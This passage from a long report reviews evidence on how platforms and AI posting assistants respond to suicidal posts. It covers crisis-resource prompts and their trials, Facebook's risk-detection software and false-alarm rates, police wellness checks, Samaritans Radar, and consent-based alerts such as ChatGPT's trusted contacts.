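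Showing the changes only partly solves the problem. A person in crisis may accept every suggestion without reading it, so the assistant should offer one or two at most. Sometimes the user has no original text to protect and has only said something like "post that I'm not okay". The assistant could then ask for a sentence in the user's own words and publish that, even if it is clumsy.

spunout's *Tips for safe sharing of mental health content online*, from an Irish youth charity, suggests asking someone you trust to read a post before you share it. An assistant can do part of this job by pointing out a detail the user may regret. But when a friend reads the draft, the friend also learns that something is wrong. If the assistant takes the friend's place, nobody does.

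### What an assistant can do that a platform cannot

A platform could offer every form of friction described above. An assistant's main advantage is that it can respond to the user's answer. Twitter's prompt had three buttons and no way for users to explain their choice. If a user explains that a worrying line comes from a song, an assistant can publish the post and drop the subject. If the user says they haven't slept for three days, it can ask who they would like to talk to. It can also vary how it asks, which might slow the fading that Katsaros and colleagues saw, though their trial didn't test this.

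An assistant with access to several accounts can also move a message from one service to another. For example, it can offer to text a draft meant for Instagram to the user's sister, who has never used Instagram, whereas a platform can suggest a private message to another of its own users.

If a user schedules a despairing message overnight, the assistant can also ask about it straight away and again just before publishing. A platform could send a notification, but without the context of the earlier conversation. The user and the assistant should agree beforehand on what will happen if the user does not answer in the morning, because silence could mean that the user is asleep or in danger.

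Users can avoid an assistant's prompts, unlike a platform's, by opening the app and posting themselves. Long delays and repeated questions are therefore likely to fail with an assistant even if they would work on a platform. A single question that the user finds worth answering is more likely to work.

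## Showing crisis resources

Meta, YouTube and X all respond to some distressed posts with a crisis-resource prompt, a message offering helplines or other support. A prompt leaves the post up, so it avoids most of the problems of removal, but it helps only if the person acts on it. Researchers have tested ways to make that more likely. One trial found a modest increase in the use of crisis services, another found no difference, and in a third study nobody reported using a service.

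### From display to benefit

Some prompts to seek help appear when a user searches for certain terms. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, 2022) describes how the blogging network Tumblr did this for more than 1,300 terms related to mental health, including slang and deliberate misspellings. Anyone who searched for one saw a panel with links to helplines and other services, and received a direct message from a chatbot run by Koko, an organisation that provides peer support and crisis tools to social networks. Other prompts appear when software classifies a post as a possible crisis, or when a worried user reports a post.

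A prompt can fail at several points. The platform has to show it to the right person, who then has to click on it, contact a service and benefit from the contact. The losses at each step multiply, so if half the people who see a prompt click on it, half of those contact a service and half of those feel better, the prompt helps one in eight of the people who see it.

On Tumblr, Koko offered an eight-minute self-help course to people who told its chatbot that they were struggling with self-harm. During the study, people opened the course 4,065 times, went past the first page 2,961 times and finished it 1,652 times. They were especially likely to leave on pages that asked them to write something. Teenagers who finished rated their self-hatred a little lower afterwards, at 5.1 instead of 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. But Dobias's study had no comparison group and no ratings from people who left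 early.

In the Swansea survey, *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, 78% of respondents had seen messages pointing to sources of help, and 34% had contacted one of the professional services. The 34% is a share of everyone who answered, and some of them may have contacted a service because a doctor or friend suggested it. The paper also reports that 53% felt these services were not relevant to them, although the count printed beside that figure, 2,179 of 4,614, comes to 47%. By either figure, about half of the respondents, almost all of whom had self-harmed, did not think the help was meant for them.

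About 80% of respondents said they would be more likely to accept help by text or messaging than through a helpline, 57% would be more likely to accept help specific to their area, and 46% would like the option of having someone contact them. One interviewee in Britain kept seeing American phone numbers. Another doubted that suggesting an enjoyable activity would do much for a person planning suicide.

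### Asking what stands in the way

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether a short automated exchange could get more people to use a crisis service. The trial ran on Koko's own app, where people anonymously described stressful situations to other users. Software checked each post and passed uncertain cases to three human moderators. In earlier testing, the software had recognised only 64% of the posts that trained staff considered a crisis, so many people who needed a prompt probably never saw one.

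In August and September 2017, this system flagged posts by 1,580 people. Koko had randomly assigned them to one of two groups when they joined. Everyone saw a list of crisis services. The 805 people in the control group then carried on using the app. The chatbot asked the other 775 how likely they were to try the services, and about a fifth answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of five common reasons for not contacting the services, and could tap any of them to read a short reply. More than half said they just wanted to chat, 43% did not want the police called, and 31% felt their thoughts were too intense. Someone who feared the police could read that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

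Koko later asked people whether they had tried any of the services. The median reply came 11 hours after the person saw the list. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the group offered the exchange said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group, a relative increase of 23% (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%). However, 59% of participants never replied. If none of them used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23 offered the exchange.

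The word "tried" leaves some doubt about what people did. About 41% of those who told the chatbot it was wrong to think they were in crisis later said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some had denied a real crisis. Others may have opened a link out of curiosity and counted that as trying the service, in which case the trial partly measured clicks.

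It is also unclear which part of the exchange worked. People who read replies to several reasons were no more likely to use a service than people who read one, though the trial was too small to settle this. Being asked a direct question may have mattered as much as the answers. The trial was also not fully independent, because Morris co-founded Koko. Its registry entry, Harvard University's *Brief Online Help-seeking Barrier Reduction Intervention* (2018), first appeared almost a year after the data collection, so readers can't use it to confirm that the researchers chose their main outcome in advance.

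### A one-minute exercise

*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) compared a hotline referral with a short exercise. In August and September 2022, Koko's software looked for crisis-related language from users aged 18 to 25 on networks including Facebook, Discord, Tumblr and Telegram. It directed people who used it to a chatbot, which asked what they were struggling with. The trial randomised 374 people whose answers suggested they were at risk.

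The control group received a crisis hotline number. The others spent about a minute on a quiz about why they were upset, what they could do to cope and whom they could talk to. They then got a plan to save as a screenshot, and hotline details.

Ten minutes later, hopelessness had fallen further among people who had done the exercise. They were also more than twice as likely to report using the resources they had been given. This ratio doesn't show how many more people used them. Use would double if it rose from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 40%, but the second change would help ten times as many people. The groups had also received different resources. Someone who followed the coping plan but never called the hotline could truthfully report using what Koko provided. The trial is therefore better evidence that people will use a plan than that they will contact a service.

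### The Dutch helpline trial

The Dutch national helpline, 113 Suicide Prevention, has an anonymous online test for suicidal thoughts. About 3,800 people complete it each month and 70% of them score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, 2024) tested a version of Koko's exchange as a way to increase that share.

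The trial enrolled 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts in autumn 2022, and left out anyone who already expected to contact the helpline. Everyone was asked why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. The 610 people in the intervention group then read a message written for the reason they had chosen, with quotations from two counsellors and someone who had sought help. The 612 in the control group read the website's usual advice. At the end, everyone chose between a button to leave and one to reach the helpline.

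The tailored messages made no clear difference. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the intervention group and 35.7% of the control group chose the helpline (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). The other 37% of those assigned closed the page early, slightly more of them from the intervention group. Counting everyone assigned, the shares choosing the helpline were 20.0% and 23.5%, respectively.

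People who had read a tailored message rated themselves more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 compared with 2.55 on a five-point scale). Because the helpline is anonymous, Van der Burgt could not check whether they contacted it. Intentions are an imperfect guide, since in Koko's trial almost a third of the people who said they were "very likely" to use a service later said they had not used it.

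### ResourceBot

*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar exchange in a phone app. The researchers recruited 74 American adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week and paid them to answer six short surveys a day for two weeks. ResourceBot appeared when someone rated their intent to end their life above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, but at most once a day.

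The app sent ResourceBot 221 times to 36 people, who opened it and submitted a response 192 times. They confirmed being in distress in 122 of those responses. They chose a kind of service to look at 100 times, picking text 81 times and phone calls 19 times. They said they were very likely to use one only 6 times. An hour after each response, the app asked whether they had contacted a service. In the 165 replies, no one said they had.

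People could also open a list of services in the app at any time. They looked up a particular service 199 times, but in the daily surveys only three people reported using any crisis resource during the two weeks. One had called a crisis line, one had gone to group therapy and one could not remember.

Before the study began, 49 of the 74 participants said a crisis line would not help them. The 25 who had called one rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. These ratings probably make helplines look worse than they are, because people who still have suicidal thoughts after calling are more likely to be eligible for such a study than people who called and recovered.

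### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | 1,580 app users with flagged posts | List of services | Said they had tried a service, about 11 hours later | 48.9% against 39.8% of those who replied |
| Cohen and colleagues | 374 flagged social media users | Hotline number | Said they had used the resources provided | More than twice as likely |
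| Van der Burgt | 1,222 people unlikely to contact the helpline | Question about reasons, then general advice | Chose the helpline button straight away | 33.1% against 35.7% of those who finished |
| Coppersmith and colleagues | 36 people in a paid study | None | Said they had used a service, an hour later | No one |

The studies disagree partly because they counted different outcomes as success. Someone who texted a crisis line later would count as a success in Koko's 2017 trial but not in the Dutch trial or the ResourceBot follow-up. Koko's participants had also just written to strangers about their problems, so they may have been more ready to talk than people filling in their sixth survey of the day.

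In the Dutch trial, the control group also had to say what was stopping them. If that question prompts people to act, both groups received the useful part, and the trial could only test the wording that followed. About a third of each group chose the helpline, far more than the usual share of test-takers who visit the contact page. This is weak evidence that the question helps, because participants had volunteered for a study and had to choose one of two buttons.

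The reasons people gave may explain more. A sentence or two can correct a mistaken belief about the police. It is much harder to answer someone who thinks their problems are not serious enough, the most common reason in the Dutch trial, or who believes the service won't help, the most common in the ResourceBot study. Many users had told Koko's team that they were in no danger and could manage alone. The team left this reason off the menu because a chatbot could not know whether it was true and might offend people by disagreeing. Koko's exchange therefore dealt mainly with objections that information could answer.

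ResourceBot's result is also less certain than it looks. The 165 replies came from at most 35 people, and the same person's answers on different days are likely to be similar. Even if the true rate of use were about 8%, a group of 35 could include no users by chance. The study shows that the tool did not work well for this group, but without a comparison group it can't show that ResourceBot had no effect.

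### Whether contacting a service helps

The last step has more evidence, though little of it comes from randomised trials. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of services that adults with suicidal thoughts could use without a referral or a long wait. Sixteen studies covered crisis support by phone or text. People were generally less distressed and less suicidal at the end of a conversation than at the beginning.

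Most of these studies followed people only during the conversation or for a short time afterwards. People tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have felt better an hour later anyway. A peer forum run by the Dutch helpline had less encouraging results. Of 106 users surveyed, 35% felt better after visiting, 53% felt no different and 12% felt worse. So a link to a forum offers something quite different from a link to a trained counsellor, even if both appear on the same card.

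A French trial should provide better evidence. Morgiève and Manon, in *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation*, describe a plan to randomise 386 people aged 18 to 25 who write to a prevention team on Facebook Messenger. Half talk to nurses or psychologists, who assess the danger and gradually help them find care. The other half receive a list of resources. The main outcome is the intensity of suicidal thoughts three months later, a much more useful measure than clicks. The trial had recruited 375 people by December 2025, and the team expects to publish first results in early 2027. Because everyone in the trial has already asked for help, it will not show how to persuade people who ignore a prompt.

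### The dispute over consent

The trial of the one-minute exercise drew strong criticism because participants had not knowingly joined it. They had accepted Koko's privacy policy and terms of service, which allowed their data to be used for research, just after software flagged them as being at risk. Stony Brook University, where some of the researchers worked, classified the project as not involving human subjects. Jessica Schleider, a co-author, said Koko had designed and run the trial and the university's team had only analysed anonymous data.

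Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called it inexcusable to try an unproven intervention on possibly suicidal people in this way. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute objected that the trial did nothing to protect people if the exercise made them feel worse. Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, replied that a separate consent form at that moment would have driven many people away before they reached help. He also argued that platforms do too little for users at risk.

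Both groups received a hotline, so the trial did not deny the control group what a platform would normally show. That does not justify experimenting on people without their knowledge. The Dutch trial weakens the practical argument for not asking for consent. Participation required informed consent, people who declined got the ordinary test, and the trial still enrolled more than a thousand people with severe suicidal thoughts in two months. However, they had chosen to visit a suicide prevention website, and people interrupted by a chatbot on Tumblr might refuse more often.

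The company behind a posting assistant would face the same problem if it tested different prompts on its users. It could ask for permission during setup, when most users are not in crisis, and let them change their minds later.

### Prompts that follow a report

Some platforms send a supportive message to a person whose post has worried another user. In the Swansea survey, 20% of respondents had seen such a message. Two-thirds thought it was helpful, and 28% said it would make them more likely to seek help, but half thought it could make someone feel isolated or lonely. Several interviewees said hearing from a friend directly would mean more. One admitted they had not always known what to say.

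People can abuse a system like this by reporting an opponent's ordinary post as suicidal after an argument. The platform then sends the opponent a message that is worded as concern but amounts to an insult. The recipient may not be able to tell whether the report was sincere. Someone who gets several malicious reports could learn to dismiss these messages, even one that arrives when they are in danger. The Swansea figures do not separate sincere reports from malicious ones, so we can't tell from them how common malicious reports are. An assistant that responds only to what its own user writes would avoid this problem.

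### What an assistant could offer instead of a card

A platform's card shows everyone much the same thing, but an assistant can ask what makes it hard for the user to get in touch and help with that. If the user hates phone calls, it can find a text service in their country and draft the first message. The draft may be worth offering, since writing seems to be one of the points where people give up. If a previous call went badly, the assistant can ask what went wrong and suggest another kind of help.

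That help can come from somewhere other than a hotline. *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024* found that, among people who had sought help in a crisis, 53% had turned to health care providers, 40% to family or friends, and 17.5% to 988, the national crisis line. An assistant could help someone write to their doctor or ask a sister to come round. It could also suggest something to do in the meantime, such as a short online session. The University of Texas' *10-Minute Digital Program Reduces Symptoms of Depression in Landmark Trial* describes a trial of more than 7,500 adults in which a ten-minute online session reduced symptoms of depression four weeks later. The participants had depressive symptoms but were not selected for being in crisis, so such a session should not replace urgent help.

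An assistant can easily talk for too long before it mentions any crisis resources. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025) tested how seven chatbots responded to a user in crisis. Only three gave a specific phone number, and two of those waited until two messages after the user had indicated suicidal thoughts. Newer models may do better. Human moderators also wait. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026), moderators shared crisis resources an average of about four minutes after their last question about risk, partly because they kept talking to calm and reassure the person. The study did not measure whether talking first made people more likely to use the resources. An assistant can give the number at once and still continue the conversation.

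An assistant also has to be careful about what it promises. Koko's message about the police included a fixed figure that staff had written in advance. An assistant composing its own reply might tell a frightened user that a helpline will never call the police, which is false. A user who then found officers at the door might not ask for help again. For facts like these, approved wording is safer than a new answer each time.

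No trial seems to have tested whether an assistant built on a language model gets more people to contact a service than a card does. Koko's 2017 exchange, the Dutch messages and ResourceBot all relied on menus and prewritten text. The closest evidence that an assistant would do better is Koko's gain of four to nine people in a hundred, but those people had chosen to use a peer-support app. Someone who asks an assistant to publish a post may want only that, and may find even a well-chosen question about helplines intrusive.

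## Detecting risk and alerting other people

A crisis-resource prompt leaves it to the person in distress to contact someone. Platforms sometimes contact someone themselves, usually by asking emergency services for a wellness check. To do this, they have to pick out a few dangerous posts from an enormous number of harmless ones. The method Facebook described in 2018 relied heavily on friends who had already read the post.

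### How Facebook scored posts

Facebook's engineers began with a list of words and phrases associated with suicide. The list caught too many harmless posts, such as jokes about dying of homework, so they trained software on examples instead (Facebook, 2018). The examples were posts reported by worried friends and relatives, together with the reviewers' decision on each.

In *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, Card (2018) described the choice of counterexamples as the team's breakthrough. An ordinary post about lunch is of very little use for training the software, because nothing in it resembles suicidal language. Posts that a friend had reported and a reviewer had judged harmless were much more useful, since many contained the jokes and exaggerations that the software had misclassified.

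The first version split each post into short runs of words. Runs more common in posts expressing suicidal thoughts got positive weights, and runs more common in other posts got negative weights. The weights of the runs in a new post produced a score for its text, and a second scorer did the same for the comments underneath.

Facebook then fed both scores into a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees and averages their results. The forest also used the time of day, the day of the week and whether the person had posted on their own page or a friend's. Card noted that experts say people often think about suicide in the early morning and on Sundays. If the final score was high enough, the post went to a trained reviewer.

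Facebook later added neural networks, which can recognise phrases with similar meanings even when the words differ. The engineers trained one of them only on comments from posts so serious that reviewers had considered sending someone in person. Friends tended to write things like "Tell me where you are" when a person was in imminent danger, and "Call anytime" under less urgent posts.

The software scored every comment separately and passed on the highest score, the average and several points in between. The highest score is useful because one comment expressing fear among fifty kind ones would barely change the average. Text from posts and comments together made up 80% of the weight in Facebook's best model, with the rest coming from other information, such as the number of reactions.

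### What a draft can't show

Facebook called friends' reports and comments the strongest signal it had. A comment such as "Are you OK?" usually comes from someone who knows how the person normally writes and thinks this post is different. An assistant reading an unpublished draft has no such signal because nobody else has seen the draft.

The assistant knows the time of day and may know the private conversation behind the draft, but that conversation contains only what the user chose to type. A friend may also know that the user has just lost a job. The assistant can partly make up for this gap by asking the user whether they are all right, though someone who wants to be left alone may say yes.

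Facebook's reliance on friends also had a weakness, because software trained on reported posts learns to recognise the distress that friends notice and report. It may do worse with people whose friends don't notice, and it has no comments to score when a post gets no replies.

### From a high score to a visit

The reviewer decided whether the person seemed to be at risk. If so, the next time the person opened the site, Facebook showed them helpline numbers and suggested contacting a friend. If the reviewer believed the person was in imminent danger, the company could contact the local authorities. Rosen's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* adds that automation helped staff find the right emergency service.

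Facebook also used the software to decide which user reports its staff should read first. Rosen said the reports the software moved up the queue reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. This use is safer because staff would have read those reports anyway, so a mistake changes only the order. That can still matter if an urgent report is moved down.

Meta now discloses much less. It has added a note to both 2018 articles warning that they may be out of date. The page it refers readers to, Meta's *Suicide prevention*, mentions only "pattern-recognition signals, such as phrases and comments of concern". Staff still review each case and contact emergency services if they think harm is imminent. The page gives no error rates and doesn't name the "many countries" in which it says the technology gets help to people.

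Meta is also extending these alerts to private conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. According to *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the company is building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenager talking to the assistant seems to be at imminent risk of suicide. By contrast, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. A draft post falls somewhere between a public post and a private conversation, since the user means other people to read it but has not yet shared it.

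### Why most alarms are false

Imminent danger is rare, so even accurate software will raise mostly false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose people ask an assistant to publish 1,000,000 drafts, and 100 of them signal imminent danger. If the software flags 90% of those 100 (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of the rest (its specificity), it will correctly flag 90 drafts and raise 9,999 false alarms.

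A second check of the flagged drafts helps a great deal. Suppose this check has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's.

| Stage | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Dangerous drafts missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Second check | 81 | About 500 | 14% | 19 |

Even after two good checks, about six out of seven alarms are false, and the system has missed nearly a fifth of the people in danger. In practice, the second check may do much worse, because checks that read the same words are likely to make the same mistakes. For example, a song lyric that misleads one language model may well mislead another. If the second check removed only half of the false alarms, fewer than 2% of the remaining alarms would be right. Having a reviewer read the whole conversation, or asking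 the user a question, adds information that the first check did not have.

How much these errors matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If the assistant only asks whether the user is all right, the first check may be good enough. The assistant would ask roughly 112 people for each one in danger, and most could answer in a few seconds. Sending police after the first check would mean about 111 mistaken visits for each correct one.

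A company could raise fewer false alarms by checking only drafts that mention despair. If there were 10,000 of these, including all 100 dangerous ones, the first check would raise 90 true alarms and 99 false ones, assuming it still cleared 99% of the harmless drafts. It probably wouldn't, because harmless drafts that mention despair are harder to clear than the drafts about holidays or work that make up most of the million.

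Real prediction tools do worse than the illustration. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies and found sensitivities of 45% to 82% and specificities of 91% to 95%. It estimated that in the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, only 0.1% of the people such a tool marked as high risk would die by suicide within the year.

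Most of these studies used health records to predict outcomes over the following months or years. Recognising danger that someone has just described should be easier, so the 0.1% does not apply directly to posts. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the tools are too inaccurate for deciding who gets help, and that hospitals should assess the needs of every patient they treat for self-harm. An assistant could likewise respond to what each user says they need, whatever their risk score.

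### What happens after a wellness check

A wellness check can save someone's life if it reaches them in time. Rediff's *UP Police-Meta Coordination Saves Life After Instagram Suicide Alert* (2026) reports that police in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh credit Meta's alerts with helping to save thousands of people. This is the police's own count, and nobody knows how many of those people would have survived without a visit.

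A year after launching the software, Facebook would not say how many checks had found a real emergency, according to WHYY's *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*. Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, said that releasing too many details could let people "play games with the system". That is a fair reason to keep the signals secret, but a less convincing reason to withhold the results, since knowing that, for example, a third of checks were unnecessary would not help anyone avoid detection.

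The results would be hard to interpret in any case. If officers find someone calm at home, the alarm may have been false, the person may have recovered since posting, or they may be hiding how they feel.

Some police visits do harm. *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence* (Halsband and Heinrichs, 2022) cites a New York Times report about a woman whom Facebook had identified as at risk. She repeatedly told the police officer that she did not intend to harm herself, but the officer forced her to have a mental health examination.

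In the United States, a police visit can also end in a shooting. *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on 10,615 people whom police shot and injured or killed between 2015 and 2020. There were signs of mental illness or substance use in 2,454 of these cases. Police had responded to 563 of those because of a suicidal or behavioural crisis, and to another 91 for a wellbeing check.

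About 81% of the 2,454 people had threatened or used violence against others, and roughly half had a gun. But 245 had shown only suicidal or self-harming behaviour. A clinician or other non-police responder was present at just 21 of the shootings. These figures can't show how dangerous a wellness check is, because Ward and colleagues did not know how many checks ended peacefully. They also don't separate out visits requested by a platform. Even a small risk matters, though, if most visits are to people who were never in danger.

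Contact with the police can also lead to care. *Role of the police in linking individuals experiencing mental health crises* reports that people had an average of 3.4 contacts with care services in the month before the police dealt with their crisis, and 7.4 in the month after. The increase was larger when officers called mental health services or took the person to a crisis centre than when they handled the matter alone. The crisis would probably have led to some of these contacts without the police. Comparing the two kinds of police response is more informative, though officers may have called for help in the more serious cases.

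Mason Marks, a doctor and legal researcher quoted by WHYY, worried that people who fear a visit from the police might stop talking openly about suicide. None of this research measured whether this happens. But in Koko's 2017 trial, many people who were unlikely to contact a crisis service did not want the police called. If people like them stopped posting, the software would have fewer posts to detect and their friends would hear less from them.

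### Why the system stayed out of the EU

In November 2017, Facebook began using the software outside the United States, but not in the European Union. Rosen did not explain why. Mental Health Today's *Facebook 'robot' moderators deployed on suicide watch* attributed the exclusion to European dislike of services that collect data without explicit consent, and noted that users could not opt out of the scanning.

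The objections became clearer in 2020, when Facebook was trying to bring the system to Europe, where data protection law gives health information extra protection. The Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK* reports that Tara Hopkins, a policy director at Instagram, said regulators might consider it a "mental health assessment" when a reviewer decides whether to send someone support. Hopkins believed the public interest justified it.

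Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the company's main regulator in the EU, had "strongly cautioned" Facebook against its first proposal. It was concerned about safeguards for sensitive data and about Facebook's failure to involve public health authorities, according to GDPR.Report's *European privacy laws to blame for continued self harm content says Instagram* (2020). The commission said it remained open to other solutions, so it had not ruled out detection altogether.

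Under the compromise, software in the EU could now make posts less visible, and could delete them automatically if it was very confident that they broke the rules (Mosseri, 2020, *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*). But it could not send them to a reviewer, who might have offered the person help. Viewers got some protection, but a person in distress could lose a post without anyone at the company checking on them. Britain allowed human review from April 2022, when the EU still did not.

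Ryan Calo, a law professor whom WHYY also interviewed, warned that companies may first use this kind of monitoring against something everyone agrees is terrible, such as suicide, and then extend it to other purposes. An assistant's maker would face the same suspicion if it scanned drafts for signs of danger, so it would need to say clearly what else it does with the results.

### Samaritans Radar

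Samaritans Radar sent its alerts to ordinary Twitter users instead of the emergency services. The charity Samaritans launched it on 29 October 2014, after seeing cases in which people had tweeted about suicide, received no reply and later died. Anyone could sign up, and Radar then searched the tweets of every account they followed for phrases that might suggest someone was struggling. If it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to offer support.

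Radar searched people's tweets without their knowledge. Samaritans argued that subscribers could already see these tweets and that the app only gave them a second chance to notice one. But Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* explains that public tweets are not always widely read. Someone with few followers who tweets at three in the morning can reasonably expect almost nobody to see it. Radar made such tweets much more noticeable, including to any stalker or bully who had signed up.

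Radar had also treated every despairing tweet as a call for help. Many people with mental health problems used Twitter to share their feelings with people who understood, and some now thought they would have to censor themselves. Opponents claimed in a petition, *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, that the app was discouraging some people from phoning the charity's helpline. That would have been a serious harm, but the claim is hard to check.

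At first only organisations could ask Radar to ignore their tweets. Samaritans extended this option to individuals after the complaints began, but people still had to know about the app to opt out. Samaritans says it suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law. In its letter to the charity, which the blog post Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduced in full, the regulator rejected the argument that public tweets raise no privacy issue. An email from a respected suicide prevention charity carries more weight than the original tweet, and people would not expect their tweets to trigger such an email.

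The regulator also mentioned media reports that only 4% of Radar's alerts were genuine. That figure is uncertain, but a low rate is likely when a list of phrases is applied to a large number of mostly harmless tweets. Radar had no reviewer to remove false alarms before they reached subscribers. Most of the people who tested it before the launch had some connection with the project, and many wanted it to succeed.

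### Trusted contacts in ChatGPT

OpenAI asks for the user's permission before alerting another person. Its trusted-contact feature, which it began introducing in May 2026, lets an adult with a personal account choose one other adult whom the company may notify if the user seems to be in serious danger. The user names the contact in the account's settings, and the contact has a week to accept. Either can end the arrangement at any time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

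An alert starts with automated monitoring of the user's conversations. At launch, OpenAI said the feature would respond to talk of self-harm that indicated a serious safety concern. The current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, refers to suicide instead. If the company applies the new wording literally, someone who self-harms without wanting to die would not set off an alert.

When the monitoring detects a possible danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact. It also encourages them to get in touch with the contact themselves and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the conversation, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. If the reviewers agree there may be a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

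The message says that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to check in. Leaving out all details and extracts from the conversation protects the user's privacy, but it also means the contact can't tell how urgent the situation is. So OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask plainly whether the person is thinking about suicide and, if so, whether they might act on it soon. Contacts who can't reach the person can try someone else close to them, and should call the emergency services if they believe the danger is immediate, so an alert to a friend may still lead to a wellness check.

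Telling the user before the review lets them contact the friend first, which may be easier once they know the friend might hear anyway. It could also lead them to stop talking or switch to another chatbot. OpenAI's pages include no figures on how users react.

The contact may not see the message for hours. A review that takes an hour is also slow, since a friend who sees a suicidal post may reply within minutes. OpenAI warns users not to rely on the feature alone and says it is not an emergency service.

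The biggest limitation may be that people have to find the feature before they need it. Rhitu Chatterjee, who reported NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), had used ChatGPT without hearing about the feature. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it during setup, and when she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of a different app. The feature did not yet work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR there had been "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

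Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that people in the charity's support groups liked the idea of choosing a contact while they were thinking clearly. Those people had already talked to others about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. She doubted that a chatbot could persuade them to name a contact.

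### Alerts with and without consent

| Alert | Who receives it | Did the person choose it? | Does someone review it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's referrals of worrying posts | Emergency services | No | Yes |
| Samaritans Radar | Any follower who had signed up | No | No |
| ChatGPT's trusted contact | One adult whom the user named | Yes | Yes |
| Meta AI's alerts about teenagers | Parents who use Instagram's supervision tools | The teenager does not pick the recipient | Yes |

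Choosing a contact in advance answers most of the objections to Radar. The user knows that the company may send an alert and has decided who will receive it, so a stalker can't simply sign up. False alarms also do less damage, because an unnecessary call from a friend is usually easier to forgive than an unnecessary visit from the police. A friend's crisis may affect people who are vulnerable themselves, but anyone who knows they could not cope with an alert can decline to be a contact.

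A user might name a partner as their contact and forget to remove them after the relationship ends badly. An assistant could reduce this risk by occasionally asking whether the contact is still the right person.

But alerts that depend on consent can be sent only for people who have signed up. If 5% of users had named a contact, and users in danger were as likely as others to have named one, about 4 of the 81 correct alarms in the earlier illustration would reach a friend. The share could be lower, since people who have told nobody about their distress may be the least likely to sign up.

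Since July 2026, Meta has alerted supervising parents in four countries if their teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Staff check each case, but Meta alerts the parents even when the teenager's meaning is unclear, and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. That may be a sensible choice for many families. It is harder to defend when a parent is causing the teenager's distress. Teenagers who expect an alert may also stop confiding in the assistant.

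The case for acting without consent is strongest when someone's life is in immediate danger. Halsband and Heinrichs compare a passer-by who finds a stranger about to attempt suicide with a company whose maintenance cameras happen to show someone in the same position. The passer-by clearly has a duty to help. The company would need to pay for staff who could respond, and most people would not expect this of a private firm. Halsband and Heinrichs conclude that Facebook has no such duty, but that companies can help prevent suicide if they follow rules that respect people's autonomy.

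Like the passer-by, a posting assistant is already talking to the person, so it can ask whether it may message someone. Neither Radar nor Facebook's software could do this. The user can pick whoever is awake and nearby, even if they never named a contact beforehand. Some users will refuse, and a few of those will be in immediate danger. The company then has to decide whether to call for help against their wishes, knowing that most alarms are false and that the help may be armed police. If the company might ever do this, it should tell users before they confide in the assistant.

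## Live broadcasts of suicidal crises

A live broadcast of a suicidal crisis may give emergency services time to reach the person. Friends can see how the person is, talk to them through the comments and call for help while the danger is still developing. But everyone watching may also see the person die, and any of them can record it. This makes live video the hardest case for a platform. Staff can't check the footage in advance, and they may have only minutes to decide whether to end the broadcast.

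### How Facebook's rule changed

Facebook opened live video to all its users in April 2016 and at first had no special rule for it. It said reviewers could interrupt a broadcast that broke its ordinary rules, and that a team was on call day and night to respond to reports. It also described live video as a way to ask for help in a crisis.

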